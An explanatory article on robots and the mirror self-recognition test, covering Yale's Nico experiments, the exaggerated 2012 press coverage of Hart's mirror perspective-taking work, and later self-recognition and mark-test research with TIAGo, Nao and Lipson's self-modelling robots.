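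Schwenkler wanted to test his proposal with virtual organisms. One question was whether an organism without reflective self-awareness or the ability to make inferences could learn to recognize itself in a mirror. Nico provides part of an answer. Its program performs Bayesian inference in the statistical sense, but it does not reason from facts about mirrors or about where it is standing. For Schwenkler, however, an organism shows recognition through its behavior, such as using the mirror to groom. Nico's program produced only a label, and the arm continued its random sweeps regardless of the label.

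## The 2012 headlines and later mirror experiments with robots

The best-known reports about Nico and the mirror test date from August 2012, five years after Gold and Scassellati published their experiment, and concern a different project. Justin Hart, another of Scassellati's doctoral students, had programmed the same robot to work out where its arm was by using a mirror. Several outlets reported that Nico would soon pass the mirror test, and a few reported that it had already passed or become self-aware.

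### How Hart's program used a mirror

In Nanowerk's *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012), Hart pointed out that a person who reached for an object's reflection instead of the object would hit the glass. People avoid this mistake when they check a rearview mirror or brush their hair in front of a mirror because they can tell from the reflection where the real object is. Hart wanted Nico to do the same.

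Hart and Scassellati (2012), in *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Without a mirror, the robot watches its arm move and learns a geometric model of the arm and cameras. From the joint angles, the model predicts where the hand is in space and where it should appear in the camera images.
2. The robot holds its hand in several positions in front of a mirror, and the cameras track the reflection of a marker on the hand.
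3. The program finds a viewpoint that is consistent with all these sightings.
4. From then on, it treats the mirror as an extra camera at that viewpoint.

The viewpoint lies behind the glass. A camera one meter in front of a flat mirror sees what a camera one meter behind it would see if the glass were an open window, except that left and right are reversed. In general, if the glass is the plane n · y = d, where n is a line of length one at right angles to the glass, a hand at position x appears to be at

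x′ = x − 2(n · x − d)n

The arm model supplies x and the cameras supply x′, and the mirror must lie halfway between them. One sighting would be enough to locate the mirror if the measurements were perfect, but using several reduces the effect of errors.

Gold's program had no model of the arm and had to determine which moving object was the robot. Hart's program started with a detailed model of the arm. It identified the hand by the marker, as NBC News (2012) explained, so it did not have to determine whether the reflection was the robot's.

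Hart and Scassellati compared the program's predictions with the measured position of the marker:

| Mean error | Hand seen directly | Hand seen in the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Position in space | 5.12 mm | 31.55 mm |
| Position in the camera image | 5.66 pixels | 18.47 pixels |

The mirror therefore made the estimate of the hand's position in space about six times less accurate. Several news reports said that Nico could also locate other objects from their reflections. The method should allow this, but the published errors cover only the robot's hand, so they do not show how well it would work for other objects.

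### How the story changed

*Robot learns to recognise itself in the mirror* (Hodson, 2012) covered the work in New Scientist on August 22. It gave the accuracy as two centimeters "in any dimension", which may be consistent with the published error of 31.55 millimeters. An equal error in all three dimensions would be 31.55/√3, or about 18 millimeters, in each.

Hodson called Nico the centerpiece of an experiment to see whether a robot could tackle the mirror test. He made clear in the article that the test was still to come, and that Nico would first have to learn the position, shape, color and texture of its head and torso. But readers who saw only the headline would have thought Nico had already passed.

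BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* reported that Nico "could soon pass a landmark test" and would take it in the coming months. On August 24, Phys.org's *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012) went further, reporting that the researchers expected Nico to pass within the next couple of months. Three days later, Physics Today summarized the BBC's story in *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012).

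Other outlets wrote as though Nico had already passed the test. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* (2012) reported that Nico had been able to pass, but also quoted Hart as saying that his task was different from Gallup's. Uproxx announced "a robot who can pass the mirror test", but wrote a few paragraphs later that Nico was trying to pass it. Vice wrote that, according to the robot's makers, "Nico knows who he is", but also said that the test would take place in the near future. In *Robot Learns ‘Self-Awareness’* (2012), the technology site KurzweilAI wrote "Another myth bites the dust" about the claim that only humans can be self-aware.

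Some reports were more careful. Live Science's *Robot Close to Passing Mirror Test* noted that no robot had ever passed, and Nanowerk's article ended on the same point.

The science site io9 published a correction, *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot*, which criticized New Scientist, the BBC and, most severely, KurzweilAI. It correctly explained that Nico had used a reflection to locate its arm and had not taken anything close to a true mirror test. But it was hard on Hodson, who had made the same point below the headline. It also described the accuracy as very poor, leaving out the words "in any dimension", and did not mention the 2007 experiment.

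io9 also argued that self-awareness in humans involves particular brain areas, and that people should remain skeptical until programmers develop something equivalent. This is a weaker argument, because a machine might do the same job in another way. The simpler objection is that Hart's program did not attempt the test.

Hart had made this distinction himself when he told Science Illustrated that his experiment was "specifically about the robot being able to use a mirror for spatial reasoning". Monkeys, too, can use a mirror this way without recognizing themselves.

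Some of the confusion probably came from the term "self-awareness", which Hart also used, but more narrowly than most readers of a headline would have understood it. He meant that a robot learns about its own body and senses, as infants do. He explained in a Yale Daily News article about his work that such a robot does not think or feel.

### The test Hart planned

Hart intended to go on to the mark test, and told the BBC that he was "trying to pass the full mirror test". According to Yale Daily News, he planned to have Nico learn a three-dimensional model of its body and coloring. He would then change something about the robot's appearance, and Nico would have to look in a mirror and identify where its body was different. He expected to do this within a few months.

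Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at the Honda Research Institute, told the newspaper that such a test would involve only "an image-processing program" and that a robot could never be self-aware in the way an animal can. The plan as reported also left out the step of touching the changed place, which Nico would only have had to identify.

There appears to be no published report that Hart ever ran the test. In *Justin Hart*, a profile from his time at the University of Texas, Hart describes his dissertation, defended in September 2014, about a robot that learns about its own senses and movements. His description does not mention a mirror test. The bibliography *Justin W. Hart*, which runs to 2025, lists no paper with "mirror" in its title after the one from 2012. The University of Texas at Austin's *Justin Hart* page lists a 2017 article by Hart and Scassellati, *Robot Self-Modeling*, which has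 the same title as the dissertation.

Later researchers do not credit him with a pass on the mirror test either. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the dissertation for its use of computer vision and geometry. In 2020, Lanillos and colleagues wrote that robots still could not pass the original test as animals do.

### Earlier claims about robots and mirrors

Coverage of Gold's own experiment was more restrained than the 2012 coverage. The Yale Daily News article compared Nico's behavior to that of a self-aware being but did not claim that the robot had passed the mark test. The blog We Make Money Not Art quoted Scassellati as saying that Nico could recognize itself in a mirror, without any claim about awareness.

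*Becoming Aware* (2010) came closest to the later headlines. It listed Nico's achievement as a milestone toward theory of mind and called mirror self-recognition the ultimate mark of self-awareness. But it also quoted Gold's reservation: "This robot did self-recognition and nothing else." He added that a person interprets a reflection using a rich background of other information.

Yale Alumni Magazine instead claimed that Nico was the first machine able to identify its own reflection. A robot at Meiji University in Japan makes this doubtful. In *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, Staedter (2005) reported for Discovery News that Junichi Takeno and colleagues had built a robot that could distinguish its mirror image from an identical robot.

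Takeno's robot had artificial neurons connected to colored lights. Red lights came on for behavior that the robot classified as its own, and green ones for another robot's behavior. Blue lights flashed when the robot was both recognizing and imitating a behavior. In one experiment, a second robot copied the first as it moved forward, stopped and backed up. In another, the first robot moved back and forth in front of a mirror, and the blue lights flashed less often. Staedter reported that the robot identified the mirror image as itself 70 percent of the time. Takeno hoped to reach 100 percent within a year.

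This report appeared in December 2005, before Nico's Bayesian program but after the Yale lab had begun using its time-window method, which also worked on reflections. So whether Nico was first depends on which program one counts and whether 70 percent is good enough to qualify as identifying a reflection. Takeno also made a much stronger claim than Gold and Scassellati. He considered imitation the best evidence of consciousness, because it requires a robot to see a behavior in another and transfer it to itself.

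### Learning the delay

Nico's 2007 program did not account for a delay between the motors and the image. Stoytchev had his robot learn its delay first. The robot, a mechanical arm with six colored markers, made 500 random movements while the program measured the time between each motor command and the first visible motion of a marker. The program kept this delay permanently and used it to judge later movements.

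Stoytchev's method resembles the lab's time-window method, but his program also kept a running estimate for each marker, so one coincidence could not settle the classification, and a marker kept its label when the arm stopped. Stoytchev reported that the method worked in increasingly difficult settings. In the last, the robot detected itself on a television monitor. Each data set was 45 minutes long, about ten times longer than in any earlier published test. However, his software only had to find colored markers, which is much easier than tracking unmarked objects as Nico's did.

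Stoytchev compared his setup to a study by Flom and Bahrick, who put socks with glowing dots on five-month-old infants. The infants saw only the dots on a screen, yet they could distinguish their own leg movements from a recording of another infant's. Children normally pass the mark test more than a year later.

Stoytchev called his result self-detection, and thought that self-recognition would require a much more detailed representation of the body. He did not supply any of the steps that Nico lacked for the mark test, nor did he claim to.

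### Predicting where the arm will appear

The robot built by Lanillos and colleagues was a TIAGo, a wheeled model with a seven-jointed arm. It recognized itself by learning to predict the position of its hand in the camera image. It had to deal with its arm appearing in an unexpected place in the mirror, a problem that Gold and Scassellati had raised for animals.

When the robot first waved in front of a mirror, its predictions were wrong and it did not classify the reflection as itself. It then spent about 10 seconds training a small neural network to predict the position of the reflected hand from the robot's joint angles. The prediction errors then became small, and the program accumulated evidence that the reflection was the robot's own.

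The program turns each prediction error into a likelihood. For an error e in one direction, the logarithm of the likelihood is

−½ (e²/σ² + ln 2πσ²)

σ is the typical size of the error, so an error of 3σ is about 55 times less likely than one of σ. A second network estimates the probability that the direction of movement in the image fits the robot's action, and the program adds the logarithm of that probability. An unexpected movement therefore quickly lowers the probability of self.

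The researchers put the robot in 10 random positions in front of the mirror and ran 10 trials in each. It classified the reflection as itself in all 100. In another 100 trials, it faced an identical robot that made the same movements with different pauses, and it always classified the other robot as not itself. A method that failed more than 3 percent of the time would be unlikely to succeed in all 100 trials, so this is stronger evidence of reliability than Nico's 20 trials. However, the vision software could handle only one moving object.

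The robot moved its arm to reduce prediction errors. In the tests with another robot or a person, it sometimes treated the other's hand as its own and followed it, an unplanned effect that Lanillos and colleagues compared to imitation.

The robot had no model of its appearance and no way to relate a place in the mirror to a place it could touch. Lanillos and colleagues wrote that it would need both for the original test.

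### Finding and touching a mark

Hoffmann and colleagues, including Lanillos, worked on these steps with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They divided the mark test into three parts: recognizing oneself in the mirror, noticing the mark, and reaching for it. They assumed the first part and concentrated on the second.

For the main test, they trained a neural network on 800 images of the robot's reflection. The network learned to predict what the face should look like from the angles of the head. To find a mark, the program compared each pixel with the prediction:

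saliency = (|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

In this formula, I is the brightness of the pixel in the mirror and Î is the predicted brightness. The program subtracts μ, the average error for that pixel. It then divides by σ², the variance of that error, because the network predicts some parts of the face, such as the eyes, less reliably than others. Without the variance, the program flagged many parts of an ordinary face and could not isolate the mark.

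The reaching was much simpler. The researchers moved the robot's head and arm by hand to reach marks at different places on the face, and recorded the joint angles. A second network learned to map the mark's position in the image directly to five joint angles, without computing where on the robot's body the mark was.

In the tests, the researchers stuck notes of different sizes and colors on the robot's face, and the robot found them and reached for them. The researchers moved the notes after each reach. After retraining, the method also worked on a second Nao with different covers and a pressure-sensitive skin. But Hoffmann and colleagues measured accuracy only for detecting marks in simulated images. For the real robots, they showed examples and gave no success rate.

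They wrote that their robot passes the test, but acknowledged that they had sidestepped parts of it. Unlike Epstein's pigeons, which had learned to peck blue dots, the Nao could detect a mark of any color because it had learned what its face normally looked like. This was one of the steps missing from Nico's 2007 trial.

The Nao's success does not show that it recognized the reflection as itself. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that an animal might see a mark on what it takes for another animal and then check its own face. They argued that this should not count as passing and that experimenters should control for it. They also recommended studying how children and animals reach for the mark, such as whether they watch their hand in the mirror or correct a poor first attempt by touch.

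In earlier work by Fuke and colleagues, a robot learned the layout of its face, which it could not see, by touching it with its hand. This method could help provide the link between sight and touch that the Nao's reaching lacked. Another team had programmed a Nao in 2015 to pass a mirror test by logical reasoning.

### Work since 2020

Lanillos's program identifies the reflection by movement, and Hoffmann's finds the mark. The programs complement each other, but neither project combined them in a single robot.

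The 2026 program by Chen, Gao and colleagues uses the whole body and handles several moving figures at once, but it does not look for marks. Lanillos and colleagues had listed both of those abilities among the other items still missing.

Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University has also worked on Hart's initial problem of how a robot can learn the geometry of its own body. In 2006, the group's robots could build only simple stick-figure models of themselves. Later robots made more detailed models but needed several cameras. A newer robot used a short video from one ordinary camera to learn how its whole body moves, which Columbia Engineering compares to looking in a mirror. The researchers call this ability "Kinematic Self-Awareness".

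Lipson's reason for the work is that robots will have to take care of themselves to become truly useful. Hart gave a similar reason in 2012, arguing that a robot with an up-to-date model of its body could adjust to wear and damage.
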